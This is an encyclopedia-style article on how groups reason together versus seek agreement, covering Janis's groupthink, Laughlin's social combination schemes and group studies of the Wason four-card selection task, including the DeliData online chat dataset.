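# Collaborative reasoning in groups: how decisions driven by argument differ from decisions driven by the wish to agree

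## What it means for a group to reason together

In collaborative reasoning, two or more people think a question through together and settle it by reasons they come to accept. The term comes from David Moshman, an American developmental psychologist. It is usually contrasted with concurrence-seeking, the name the Yale psychologist Irving Janis gave in the early 1970s to a striving for agreement that crowds out the weighing of alternatives. Juries, boards, hiring panels and cabinets do both, often within one meeting. Psychologists have studied the difference using evidence ranging from logic puzzles to the records of governments at war.

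Suppose a housing association needs a new boiler, and its committee of five unanimously chooses the cheaper of two bids. Before they agree, one member points out that the cheaper bid leaves out the removal of the old boiler, so they ring the firm, add the cost, and find that the bid is still lower. Another member prefers the more expensive firm for its warranty. The committee reads both warranties and finds that they cover the same parts for the same number of years, so she drops her objection.

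A second committee considers the same two bids. The chair opens by saying that the cheaper one looks fine. The member who worries about the warranty keeps quiet because last month's meeting ended in a quarrel. Someone remarks that everybody seems happy, and all five vote for the cheaper bid, so the minutes of the two meetings would look alike.

Moshman's definitions fit the first committee. He defines thinking as the deliberate coordination of one's inferences to serve a purpose, and reasoning as thinking that a person holds to standards in order to reach conclusions they could justify. In collaborative reasoning, two or more people deliberately coordinate their thinking to reach justifiable results. The results need not be correct, so a group with bad information can reason well and still be wrong. Collaborative reasoning doesn't require harmony either, and the first committee arrived at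 its reasons through a disagreement.

Janis wrote in *Groupthink* that groupthink sets in when concurrence-seeking grows so dominant in a close-knit group that it "tends to override realistic appraisal" of the alternatives. Groupthink is the whole model, with causes, symptoms and bad decisions, which he drew from Kennedy's advisers and other government circles. Concurrence-seeking is the process at its centre. Janis meant that members suppress their doubts without noticing, because they have taken on the group's norms and feel inclined to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. He thought that members of close groups would be less likely to hide doubts for fear of punishment. The silent member of the second committee is therefore a mild case. In a stronger one, the worry about the warranty would never have formed, and asking the members whether they sincerely agreed would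 not have revealed anything.

Consensus here means only that all members give the same answer, however they came to it. Both committees reached consensus, so unanimity does not show which process a group used. It can also mislead the members. Janis noted that people who respect one another tend to take a unanimous view as true because it is unanimous, and that they count a silent colleague as a supporter. The psychologist Norman Maier observed in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* (1967) that groups often confuse reaching agreement with finding the right answer.

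Agreement still has value. Maier also argued that a mediocre solution that everyone accepts can work better than a good one that nobody will carry out, and five people who all support the choice of boiler will have an easier time with the tenants. *Voting, deliberation and truth* separates the two kinds of merit. Ending in a consensus that all members endorse is a procedural merit, and tending to get the facts right is an epistemic one. Practical merits, such as speed and ease of use, are a third kind, and no procedure is best on all three.

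### Signs that reasons settled the matter

The outcome does not show whether a group reasoned together, so researchers look at how the group reached it and what its members take away. One sign is what happens to a lone member who has the better argument. That person can persuade the others if the group is driven by argument, but gives in or never speaks if it is driven by the wish to agree. Maier reported that in groups without a leader, minority opinions had little influence on the solution even when they were correct. But a lone member can also persuade the others just by sounding sure. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, therefore measured how confident people were before the discussion and read their written justifications to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who guessed correctly has no argument to offer, so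 their failure to persuade others should not count as a failure of argument.

How members perform alone afterwards also helps show whether the group reasoned together. A member who accepted the reasons should be able to give the answer again without the group, and ideally solve a new problem with the same structure but different surface details, while a member who merely went along should return to their earlier answer. Researchers can check this by testing people alone, together and then alone again, as Massolo and Traversi did in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*.

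*Correct Me if I'm Wrong* reports an experiment in which people answered a problem about what must happen to carbon emissions for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to level off. Before talking, 52.5% of the people later put in pairs had the right answer. After talking, 65% of the pairs agreed on it. When the experimenters then asked each person privately what they would have chosen regardless of the joint answer, the figure fell back to 52.5%. The rise to 65% was small enough to be chance, so the result is weak evidence about pairs in general, but it illustrates why the joint answer alone is a poor guide to what each person has understood.

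Researchers can also watch what happens to objections once agreement is near. Janis listed the failure to re-examine the favoured option when new risks come to light among the products of groupthink. Maier and his colleague Hoffman measured something close to this in ordinary groups of three or four by counting the supportive comments on each proposed solution and subtracting the critical ones. The first solution to reach a balance of plus 15 became the group's choice about 85% of the time, whatever its quality, and better solutions that came up later got little consideration. A talkative minority can bring a solution to plus 15, because the balance is based on the number of comments, not the number of people making them.

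The first solution a group settles on may not be the best it can produce. In an earlier experiment, Maier and Hoffman asked untrained leaders to get a second solution from their groups, and it tended to be better than the first. Maier thought this was because the dominant member had already won his point and stopped dominating.

A group whose members disagree openly can still fail to reason together. Maier separated problem-solving talk, in which people try out ideas and listen in order to understand, from selling, in which they defend opinions they have already formed and listen in order to refute. He thought that once members have favourites, they tend to try to win instead of looking for the best answer. *Reasoning and Argumentation* (Mercier, 2025) concludes from experiments that discussion helps when members share incentives but disagree about something. A group that already agrees does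 not meet these conditions, and neither does one whose members each want their own proposal to win.

### Tasks with and without a demonstrable answer

The sign of the lone correct member applies only when someone can be shown to be correct. Patrick Laughlin, a social psychologist at the University of Illinois, placed group tasks on a scale according to how far an answer can be shown to be correct. At one end are intellective tasks, whose correct answer can be demonstrated within an accepted system such as logic or arithmetic. At the other are judgmental tasks, which are matters of evaluation or taste and have no generally accepted way to demonstrate an answer. In the boiler decision, working out which bid costs less over ten years at stated prices is an intellective task, while deciding whether a quieter boiler is worth another thousand pounds is a judgmental one.

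Demonstrability depends on the people as well as the problem. Reformed Journal's *Make Truth Great Again* sets out Laughlin's four conditions for it: the group agrees on a system of rules, it has enough information to solve the problem, the member with the answer is willing and able to explain it, and the others know enough to recognise a correct answer. An algebra problem is demonstrable among people who know algebra, but not among people who don't, because they can't tell whether a solution is correct.

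Laughlin then asked how many members must already hold an answer for the group to adopt it. Roughly, the easier the answer is to demonstrate, the fewer members are needed. He called the patterns he described social combination schemes, and three of them matter most here.

Under the "truth wins" rule, a group reaches the correct answer if at least one member has it. For example, five people are asked what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Four say ten cents. The fifth says five cents and shows that a ten-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20, so the group answers five cents.

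Under truth-supported wins, a group adopts the correct answer if the member who has it gets support from at least one other member. Suppose five people try to guess the hidden rule behind the numbers 3, 5, 7. One proposes "each number is two more than the last", which happens to be right, but "consecutive odd numbers" also fits, so the others have no particular reason to prefer his suggestion. If a second member had arrived at the same rule, the group would adopt it.

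*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with four people working separately on rule-finding problems, and the results fit this scheme. The groups found correct rules at the rate of the second-best individual, as they should if a group succeeds only when two of its members would have succeeded alone. They rejected implausible rules as well as the best individual did, which also makes sense because one person can demonstrate that a rule is wrong with a single counterexample.

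Under the majority scheme, the group adopts the answer that most members held beforehand. In Laughlin's version, "most" means two thirds, so if four of five members prefer one poster design, the group picks it. If they split three to two, the scheme alone does not predict the group's choice.

The choice of scheme greatly affects how well a group can do. Suppose each of five people, working independently, has a 20% chance of finding the right answer. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The other figures come from the same binomial calculation.

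| Scheme | Correct members needed, out of five | Chance that the group starts with that many |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | 67% |
| Truth-supported wins | 2 | 26% |
| Majority (two thirds) | 4 | 0.7% |

The schemes describe which starting answers lead to which group answers, but not why. We would expect good argument to produce a truth-wins pattern, but deference can produce it too. *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016) gives the example of a group that needs the freezing point of alcohol and simply believes its chemist. Similarly, a majority pattern doesn't show that a group was concurrence-seeking. When nobody can prove an answer, the number of people who independently hold a view is some evidence for it, so giving way to four colleagues may be reasonable.

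### Better than which individuals?

Laughlin (2011), in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving*, holds that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals. Maier, surveying the research of his day, wrote that one could cite evidence that groups were better, worse or no different. These conclusions differ partly because "better than individuals" has several meanings.

The most lenient test of a group is whether it outperforms its average member. Researchers call a group that does so weakly synergetic, and one that outperforms its best member strongly synergetic. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* notes that groups often have difficulty achieving either kind of synergy. A third test compares the group's answer with the mean of the answers its members give independently, without any discussion, or with a majority vote if the answers are not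 numbers.

One question Hastie and colleagues asked students was how many stations Chicago's elevated railway had in 2013. The answer is 145. Suppose five people write down 90, 120, 140, 180 and 210, then talk it over and settle on 170.

| Answer | Stations | Distance from 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | (varies) | 37 |
| Group after discussion | 170 | 25 |
| Best member | 140 | 5 |
| Mean of the five independent answers | 148 | 3 |

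This group has comfortably beaten its average member. It has also lost to the member who said 140, and to a pocket calculator.

The mean does so well because errors on opposite sides cancel. The five people are off by −55, −25, −5, +35 and +65, which add up to +15, so the mean is off by 3. The average member's error of 37 comes from the same five numbers with the minus signs removed. So the mean can never be further from the truth than the average member is, and it is closer unless everybody errs in the same direction. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) accordingly treats cases where the average forecast fails to beat the average forecaster as rare. At least on numerical estimates, then, beating the average member is no evidence of collaborative reasoning, because people who have never met can do it when their estimates are averaged.

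Beating the best member is much harder, and the comparison is a little unfair to the group, which usually cannot know in advance who its best member is. On a single puzzle, a group that follows the "truth wins" rule can at most match that person, because somebody must already have the answer. Over a series of puzzles it can do better. If one member can solve the first six of ten and another can solve numbers five to nine, the group solves nine, three more than its best member, even though nobody has a new idea during the discussion.

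Some groups seem to do more than share answers. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), participants proposed equations to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. Pairs were slower than the larger groups. Members may also gain something lasting. *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* reports that people whose groups had outperformed their best member improved most in their own later decisions.

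The statistical average is a demanding standard for guesses about quantities, because individual errors tend to cancel, but a poor one for the bat-and-ball problem, where four wrong answers of ten cents do not. Hastie and colleagues describe another kind of problem where averaging fails. The facts needed for the answer are scattered among the members, and each person's share points to the wrong answer. No vote or average of their separate opinions will produce the right one, so members have to tell each other what they know.

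## Twenty student groups and the four-card problem

In 1966 the English psychologist Peter Wason published a logic puzzle, the selection task, that most people get wrong. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule to test is that if one side of a card shows a vowel, the number on its other side is even. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

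Only a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule, so a card is worth turning over only if it could have that combination.

| Card | What the other side might show | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| E | An even number, which fits the rule, or an odd number, which breaks it | Yes |
| K | Any number, since the rule covers only vowels | No |
| 4 | A vowel, which fits the rule, or a consonant, which the rule allows | No |
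| 7 | A consonant, which the rule allows, or a vowel, which breaks it | Yes |

The answer is E and 7. The rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind the 4, but that card is tempting because a vowel there would look like confirmation. The 7 is easy to overlook because odd numbers do not appear in the rule.

Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970) pooled the results of four early versions with 128 participants. Nearly half chose the equivalent of E and 4, a third chose the equivalent of E alone, and about one in twenty-five got it right. Later experiments have usually found a success rate closer to one in ten. In *Reasoning as a social competence*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber observes that such poor performance needs explaining, because elementary deduction is enough to solve the problem.

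Part of the explanation is that people can often make the inference but don't think to make it. Jonathan Evans and colleagues (1993) reviewed experiments in which people read a rule of this kind, learned that a card had no even number, and had to say what followed. On average, about 60% correctly concluded that it had no vowel. Far fewer pick the 7 in the selection task, which uses the same logic, because they have to realise for themselves that the 7 matters.

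The puzzle is a useful test of groups. It is an intellective task, so a member who has the answer can in principle demonstrate that it is correct. Very few people solve it alone, so a real advantage for groups should be easy to see.

### The experiment

David Moshman and Molly Geil, of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, gave the selection task to 143 undergraduates and reported the results in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998). Thirty-two students worked alone. Ten groups of five or six discussed the problem from the start. In another ten groups of the same size, each member wrote down an answer before the discussion.

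Three of the 32 students who worked alone (9%) chose E and 7. So did seven of the ten groups that talked from the start, and eight of the ten whose members answered alone before talking. Other researchers have since repeated the comparison and also found that groups did much better than individuals.

Of the 57 people in the groups whose members answered before the discussion, 12 were right at first. During the discussion, 37 changed their answers, 35 of them towards the correct one.

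In an encyclopedia article, Mercier cites the experiment as an example of "truth wins." Moshman and Geil argued that group members typically built the case for E and 7 together, and that the resulting structure of arguments was more sophisticated than what most individuals produce. On their view, discussion could create a solution as well as spread one that a member already had.

Members need to talk if they build the solution together, but if discussion only spreads one member's solution, we could get the same benefit by giving everyone the test and asking whoever did best.

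### Alice, Ben, Carol, Dan and Earl

Moshman and Geil support their claim with transcripts of the discussions. In Group 1, five students they call Alice, Ben, Carol, Dan and Earl began by checking which cards could support the rule.

Most people approach the puzzle by looking for cards that could support the rule. The E could, because an even number behind it would be an instance of the rule, and so could the 4, because a vowel behind it would be another. The K and the 7 could not, since neither can be half of a vowel-and-even pair. E and 4 is therefore a sensible answer to the question they are asking, and arguing about individual cards will not change their minds while they are asking it.

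The group then asked which cards could disprove the rule. The E is still needed, but now because an odd number behind it would be a counterexample. The 4 is no longer needed, because the rule could still be true whatever is behind it, and neither is the K. The 7 is of no interest to anyone looking for support, but it now matters as much as the E, because a vowel behind it would also disprove the rule.

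So the members of Group 1 changed the standard they applied to the cards. Once people accept that a test of a rule should be able to refute it, they can work out the rest with logic they already have. This fits Moshman's definition of reasoning as thinking that people hold to standards. It also fits his account of how logic develops. *Reasoning, Argumentation, and Deliberative Democracy* (2021) explains that even preschool children routinely make correct inferences, and that later development is largely in understanding logic and regulating one's inferences. Everyone makes this kind of progress until about the age of twelve, but after that it varies greatly between people. Adults who choose E and 4 can usually see that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but they have not asked themselves whether anything could break it.

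Group 2 reached the right answer differently, by combining the partial solutions of two members, Frank and Hal. This is possible in the selection task because getting from the usual answer of E and 4 to the right one takes two corrections, adding the 7 and dropping the 4, and a person can see the need for one but miss the other. Johnson-Laird and Wason had described people who choose E, 4 and 7 as having partial insight, because they realise that the 7 could refute the rule but still want to turn over the 4. Someone who chooses E alone has left out the 4 but hasn't thought of the 7. If these two people compare their reasons, they can work out the right answer together, although both started with a wrong one.

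### Time, conformity and the influential member

Moshman and Geil considered and rejected three ways a group might outperform individuals without collaborative reasoning: extra time, conformity and the influence of one individual.

Groups usually take longer than individuals, so they may have thought about the problem for longer, but time alone probably wouldn't help much with this puzzle because people who get it wrong tend to be satisfied with their answers. Wason sometimes showed participants a vowel on the back of the card that corresponds to the 7, and many agreed that it broke the rule but still defended their decision not to choose it. Experimenters who offered money for correct answers have generally found little improvement either. Still, Moshman and Geil had no condition in which people answered alone and then thought again alone, so their design doesn't directly measure the effect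 of a second look.

Conformity is easier to rule out, at least in the sense of giving way to the majority. Only about a fifth of the members were right before they talked, so the majority was wrong in most groups. If members had mainly moved towards the most common answer, discussion should have made the groups worse, but 35 of the 37 changes were improvements.

Individual influence is the hardest alternative to dismiss, because one persuasive member can pull a group towards the truth as well as away from it. Mike Oaksford and colleagues (1999) suggested that people may try harder in groups, and also proposed a version of individual influence in which members recognise who is cleverest and accept that person's answer without needing the argument. But students would struggle to pick out the right person by general cleverness. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (1998) found a correlation of only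 0.33 between general ability and success on the selection task, so ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in who solves it.

The transcripts are also evidence against deference. Most members kept their answers until the others had shown them why they were wrong, whereas people who are deferring don't need an explanation. But transcripts don't show well whether members were persuaded by explanations or by confidence, a question that Trouche and colleagues later took up.

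### Where the idea of co-construction comes from

Moshman and Geil drew on an older view of reasoning. The Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget wrote in the 1920s that logical reasoning "is an argument which we have with ourselves". Mercier (2011) starts from this remark in *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children* and also quotes Piaget's later statement that logic cannot develop without social interaction. Piaget thought that children learn most about reasoning from their peers, because a child can contradict another child and has to answer the reply, but tends to accept what an adult says.

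The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the related suggestion of explaining rationality through a theory of argumentation. He described an ideal discussion in which participants yield only to the better argument, never to rank or pressure. Moshman and Geil also drew on the philosopher Robert Binkley, who wrote about how argument among people relates to reasoning within one person.

On Piaget's view, people argue with each other first, and reasoning alone is an imitation of that, often a bad one because nobody is there to object. Psychologists have mostly started from the individual and treated a group as several people reasoning alone in the same room. If Piaget is right, that order should be reversed, and it is less surprising that a group can produce an argument that no single member could have put together.

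Mercier and Sperber make a similar prediction on evolutionary grounds. In their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved mainly to help people convince others and judge others' arguments. People are therefore biased towards finding reasons for their own side, but fairly good at assessing the reasons other people give. This would explain why someone who has chosen E and 4 finds reasons to keep them, yet can follow an argument for the 7 when somebody else makes it.

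Moshman disagrees with them about where the ability comes from. He holds that people construct rationality over time by reflecting and by coordinating with others, rather than inheriting it in their genes or learning it from the environment. The four-card experiment can't settle this, because groups should beat individuals under either account.

### How many groups should have solved it?

Moshman and Geil compared groups with individuals, but a group of six has six chances of including someone who can solve the puzzle alone. Groups would have to succeed more often than this advantage predicts to show that their members worked out the solution together.

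The psychologist Irving Lorge and the statistician Herbert Solomon worked out this calculation long before Moshman and Geil's experiment. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave three transport puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands must take their wives across a river in a small boat. Three of the 21 individuals solved it, and so did three of the five groups. Shaw attributed the groups' higher success rate to interaction among their members. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) asked how often a group would succeed if interaction contributed nothing and the group needed only one member who could solve the problem. Laughlin calls this "truth wins". If each of a group's k members has a probability P of solving the problem, the group's chance of success is 1 − (1 − P)^k.

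With P = 3/21 and k = 4, the formula gives 46%. The groups' actual rate was 60%, but with only five groups the difference could easily be due to chance. The formula also fitted the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle (33% expected, 40% observed). It failed for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which three groups solved but no individual did.

We can apply the same formula to the selection task. If we take the students who worked alone as the guide, P is 3/32. A group of five then has a 39% chance of including a solver, and a group of six has a 45% chance. The average across the twenty groups is about 42%, so we would expect eight or nine to succeed, but 15 did. If the true probability were 42%, 15 or more successes would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand. On this comparison, the truth-wins model can't account for the groups' success.

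But three successes among 32 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 25%. Of the 57 students who wrote down an answer before their discussions, 12 (21%) were right, which gives a second estimate. With P = 12/57, the chance of including a solver rises to 69% for a group of five and 76% for a group of six, or about 74% averaged over these ten groups. Eight of the ten succeeded, about as many as we would expect.

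| Scheme | Expected success if 9% can solve it alone | Expected success if 21% can |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins (one correct member is enough) | 42% | 74% |
| Truth-supported wins (two needed) | 9% | 34% |
| Majority (two thirds needed) | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Observed | 75% of all twenty groups | 80% of these ten groups |

If we combine everyone who answered alone, 15 of 89 were right, or 17%. Truth wins would then give a success rate of about 64%, or roughly 13 of the 20 groups. At that rate, 15 or more groups would succeed about one time in five, so the result gives no reason to look for another explanation.

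The contrast between 9% and 75% is weaker evidence for co-construction than it looks, because most of the gap could come from members who had solved the puzzle before anyone spoke. The group results are far above what the other two schemes would give, which is good evidence that a correct minority usually prevailed, even though the correct answer strikes most people as wrong at first.

### The groups without a solver

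The best evidence for co-construction is in the results of individual groups, which the totals don't show. In seven of the ten groups whose members answered individually first, at least one person was right. Five of those seven groups then reached the correct answer, as did all three groups in which nobody had been right.

Truth wins therefore predicts seven successes, close to the actual eight, but it is wrong about half of the groups. It predicts failure for the three groups without a solver, which succeeded, and success for two groups with a solver, which failed.

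In the two failed groups, having the right answer was not enough to persuade the others. If each of the 37 changes was a switch between a wrong answer and the right one, then 12 + 35 − 2 = 45 people were right at the end. That is exactly the number of people in the eight successful groups if both failed groups had six members. On this reading, each failed group had one solver, who gave up the correct answer. The other ten solvers were spread over five groups, an average of two each. That would suggest that a correct member was more likely to persuade the group when another member also had the answer, as in Laughlin's truth-supported wins, but this is an inference from totals and there were only two failed groups.

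Three groups are also few, and a group without a solver could succeed in other ways. A student who wrote "E and 4" might have solved the problem alone on a second look. If 15% of those who were wrong would have corrected themselves in this way, a group of six non-solvers would have a 62% chance of including at least one of them, and three such groups would all succeed about one time in four. We don't know whether 15% is realistic, because the study had no condition in which people reconsidered their answers alone.

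Lorge and Solomon offered another explanation for groups that do better than truth wins predicts. In their second model, a problem has two stages, and a group succeeds if some member can solve the first and some member, not necessarily the same one, can solve the second. If 15% of people can solve both stages, 15% only the first and 15% only the second, a group of four succeeds 61% of the time. This was close to the 60% that Shaw found on the river-crossing puzzle, but Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to fit, so the match doesn't prove the model right.

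Frank and Hal look like a real case of this. Suppose that among people who fail the selection task, a quarter see that the 7 matters but keep the 4, and another quarter drop the 4 but miss the 7. A group of six with no solver would have a 66% chance of including at least one of each, so three successes out of three would not be surprising.

Whether this counts as co-construction is partly a matter of definition. Lorge and Solomon presented the model as an alternative to interaction, in which the group's superiority comes only from its members' pooled abilities. This is plausible in a river-crossing puzzle, because once somebody makes a correct first move everyone can see the new position and carry on. Partial answers are harder to combine in the selection task. Someone who wants to turn over E, 4 and 7 and someone who wants to turn over only E disagree about two cards, and each is right about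 one. Adding their answers together would give E, 4 and 7, and keeping only what they agreed on would give E. To reach E and 7, they have to work out who is right about each card, and for that they need reasons.

Even if pooling explains how the three groups had the materials for a solution, it doesn't explain how they selected the correct parts. The transcripts, unlike the arithmetic, show some of this process. In Group 1 the decisive step was changing the question, and in Group 2 it was joining two partial answers. Neither group seems to have waited for its best member to announce the solution. But the transcripts don't show how many groups would have reached the answer anyway, because a silent solver in another group would have produced the same final result.

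Moshman and Geil's stronger claim, that groups typically build arguments their members could not build alone, therefore rests mainly on three groups and on an interpretation of the discussions. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that students with the right answer mostly persuaded the others by explaining it, on a problem where most students began with a wrong answer that felt right.

### When groups are rational

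In his 2021 book, Moshman treats argument among people as collaborative reasoning. He claims that small groups that reason together are sometimes more rational than any of their members, though groups can also be less rational than their members. The success of some groups is one of his three reasons for cautious optimism about human rationality and democracy. The others are that research supports a higher opinion of individuals' rationality than people often hold, and that education can promote further progress.

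He argues that which way a group goes depends on respect for reasons and respect for persons. Respect for reasons means judging an answer by what members can say for it. In the selection task, a group with this respect considers an objection to the 4 on its merits, whoever makes it. Respect for persons means treating the others as people who have reasons of their own and can change their minds. A group that has only respect for reasons might dismiss a slow member who still defends E and 4, and would lose the chance to find out whether its own argument can convince someone who doubts it.

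Moshman also names the size, circumstances and functioning of the group. With 21% of people able to solve the puzzle, the chance of including a solver is 38% for a pair and 94% for a group of twelve, and it keeps rising with every extra member. But in his account, a larger group also gives each person less time to speak and makes it harder to answer objections one by one, so a solver may never get the argument across. All of Moshman and Geil's groups had five or six members, so the experiment can't show where the gain from extra members stops.

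The 1998 groups also worked in favourable circumstances. The students were peers, the puzzle had a provable answer, and nobody's job, reputation or politics depended on the outcome. Moshman and Geil did not vary these circumstances, so Moshman's later conditions come from wider research and political philosophy. The experiment is more an example of groups that met those conditions than a test of them.

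Moshman gives particular weight to intellectual freedom, which lets members form and express their own views and hear those of others. A student who sees that the 7 matters can't help the group if she keeps quiet for fear of being mocked, and nobody will explain a mistake to a student who hides it. He considers this freedom as important to a democracy as to a small group, but he distinguishes the two because a society works through institutions such as courts, legislatures and science as well as through conversation.

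The last chapter of the book uses the Borg from *Star Trek* as its example of the opposite. The Borg are a collective of part-machine beings who have little individual agency and absorb every civilisation they meet. They would never disagree about which cards to turn over. Moshman worries that humans might become like this on their own. He argues that reasons and persons can't exist without each other, so a group that wants the benefits of argument has to leave its members free to remain unconvinced.

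## The four-card problem repeated in auctions, online chats and groups of language models

Groups have continued to outperform individuals on the selection task since the Nebraska experiment, though by smaller margins. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, found that 9% of individuals and 50% of groups chose the right cards. Mercier, Deguchi and colleagues (2016), in *The benefits of argumentation are cross-culturally robust*, found that 20% of individuals and 63% of groups did so in Japan. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, compare these figures with Moshman and Geil's.

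By the truth-wins formula, if 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a group needs about seven members for an even chance of containing a solver, so 50% would be a strong result for a small group. If 20% can solve it, groups of four and five should succeed 59% and 67% of the time. The Japanese figure would require only one persuasive solver in each successful group.

Mercier and colleagues chose Japan because most earlier participants were Westerners, and some psychologists held that collectivist cultures discourage argument. In their second experiment, people estimated the weights of animals alone, then after seeing a partner's estimates, then after discussing them, and finally alone again. The benefit of discussion appeared only in the last, private estimates. Mercier and colleagues suggest that people had given way to their partners to preserve harmony, even when they knew it didn't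 make the answer more accurate. The joint answers looked worse than what people privately thought, the opposite of the result with the carbon dioxide problem.

In *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan*, Boku, Yama and Mercier (2018) tested people alone, in small groups, alone on a transfer task and alone again after a delay. They used an intellective task, meaning a problem with a demonstrably correct answer. Massolo and colleagues list it with an "either... or" puzzle rather than with the four-card problem. Groups with a member who had already found the answer agreed on it, and most other groups found it too. People kept their gains in the transfer tasks. Boku and colleagues say the success of groups without a solver differs from Western results, but all three such groups in Nebraska had also succeeded.

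### Learning from competitors

Maciejovsky and Budescu also replaced discussion with competitive auctions. Members of an ordinary group share a goal, but a bidder who has worked out the answer has no reason to explain it to the others. Participants still learned as much from the auctions as from the discussions, and they applied what they had learned to new reasoning problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to people seeing what their choices earned and to the auction pooling information that different people held.

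*The Effect of Payoff Feedback and Information Pooling on Reasoning Errors* describes four earlier auction studies with similar results. In some of the auctions, uninformed traders learned the solution from informed ones, and people reasoned better on their own afterwards.

Being able to solve a new problem alone is one of the signs that a person has accepted reasons rather than gone along with a group. The auctions show that people can learn to do this without anyone arguing with them, since someone who loses money on a wrong answer learns that it was wrong without hearing why. The Nebraska students had no payoffs, so they can't have improved this way. But because argument isn't the only way to improve on the puzzle, a group's improvement is weaker evidence of good argument than it would otherwise be.

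In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Girotto and colleagues (2015) asked people to solve the selection task and estimate how well individuals and groups do on it. American, Indian and Japanese participants, European managers and psychologists of reasoning all underestimated how much discussion helps. They did so even after hearing the correct answer explained or solving the problem in a group themselves. Managers who underestimate discussion have little reason to call a meeting, even when it would solve the problem.

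### Five hundred groups in chat rooms

Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2023) published *DeliData*, a set of 500 text chats in which small groups discuss the selection task. Eighteen of the groups were volunteers from a university psychology department, and the other 482 were workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each person answered alone, joined a chat for about five minutes and then submitted a revised answer. The workers got $2, plus $1 if they were right.

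| Setting | Right alone | Right with or after a group |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska students | 9% | 75% of groups |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% of groups |
| Mercier and colleagues | 20% | 63% in groups |
| DeliData, volunteers | 19% | 57% of members |
| DeliData, paid workers | 11% | 32% of members |

Several differences from Nebraska could explain the smaller gain among the paid workers. The Nebraska students talked face to face in groups of five or six, and each group gave one answer. The people in DeliData typed to strangers in smaller groups and didn't have to agree. An average chat had 28 messages and about 240 words in total. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) reanalysed the data and found that about a fifth of the 1,974 participants never posted anything, so if one of them had the right answer, the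 rest of the group never saw it.

The volunteers wrote more than the paid workers, about 39 messages per chat, which Karadzhov and colleagues attributed to greater dedication. The volunteers also performed better at the start, so ability may be part of the explanation. The figures for paid workers probably make online chat in general look better than it is, because the researchers excluded 160 conversations that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active members.

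A third of the 100 groups that Shao examined had at least one member who was right at the start, and a third of all participants ended up right. That is about the share expected if a correct member always persuaded the rest, but the match is largely a coincidence, as it was in Nebraska. When exactly one member had the answer, that person convinced anybody else in only 35% of chats. Groups talked a correct member into a wrong answer in 4% of all chats. In 43.8% of the groups where somebody was right at the end, nobody had been right at the start.

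This last figure is close to Nebraska's, where three of the eight successful groups had begun without a solver, and it comes from far more groups. A group counted if even one member was correct at the end, so these groups did not necessarily adopt the answer. As in Nebraska, some people may also have corrected themselves without help from the others, especially since the instructions warned them that most people get the task wrong.

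One of the published transcripts does show a group working out the answer together. Its members, identified by animal names, were looking at A, S, 6 and 7. Alpaca had chosen only the A, Leopard the S and the 6, and Tiger the A, the 6 and the 7. Tiger explained that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Alpaca objected to the 6, because the rule doesn't say that every even number has a vowel behind it. Leopard switched to the A and the 7, and Tiger then questioned the 6 too and dropped it. Alpaca had needed to add the 7 and Tiger to drop the 6, the same two corrections that Frank and Hal gave each other in Nebraska.

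In another transcript, Beaver wanted to turn all four cards and Bee two of them. Narwhal argued that they needed to turn only the A, since an even number behind it would be a good sign that the rule was true, while turning a consonant or an odd number would not help. Bee asked why, thought the explanation made sense and agreed, as did Beaver. Their answer was wrong. They had exchanged reasons politely and accepted them, but nobody looked for a card that could break the rule.

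### Why 64% improved, or only 41%

Karadzhov and colleagues report that 64% of the groups did better after talking. Shao, working with 100 of the same groups, puts the figure at 41%. The main reason is that they scored the answers differently. Karadzhov and colleagues' graded score gives a quarter of a point for each card that a person treats correctly, by turning over the vowel and the odd number and leaving the other two. Shao's exact score gives credit only for the right pair. With the cards E, K, 4 and 7, the scores look like this:

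| Answer | Graded score | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| E and 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All four cards | 0.5 | 0 |
| E only | 0.75 | 0 |
| E, 4 and 7 | 0.75 | 0 |
| E and 7 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose three people all begin with E and 4, and one of them adds the 7 during the chat. Their average graded score rises from 0.5 to 0.58, but their exact score stays at zero. The choice of groups affects the improvement rate much less than the choice of score does. On the exact score, Shao found improvement in 35.8% of the other 400 groups, which brings the rate for all 500 to about 37%. On a different graded measure, 77% of Shao's 100 groups improved.

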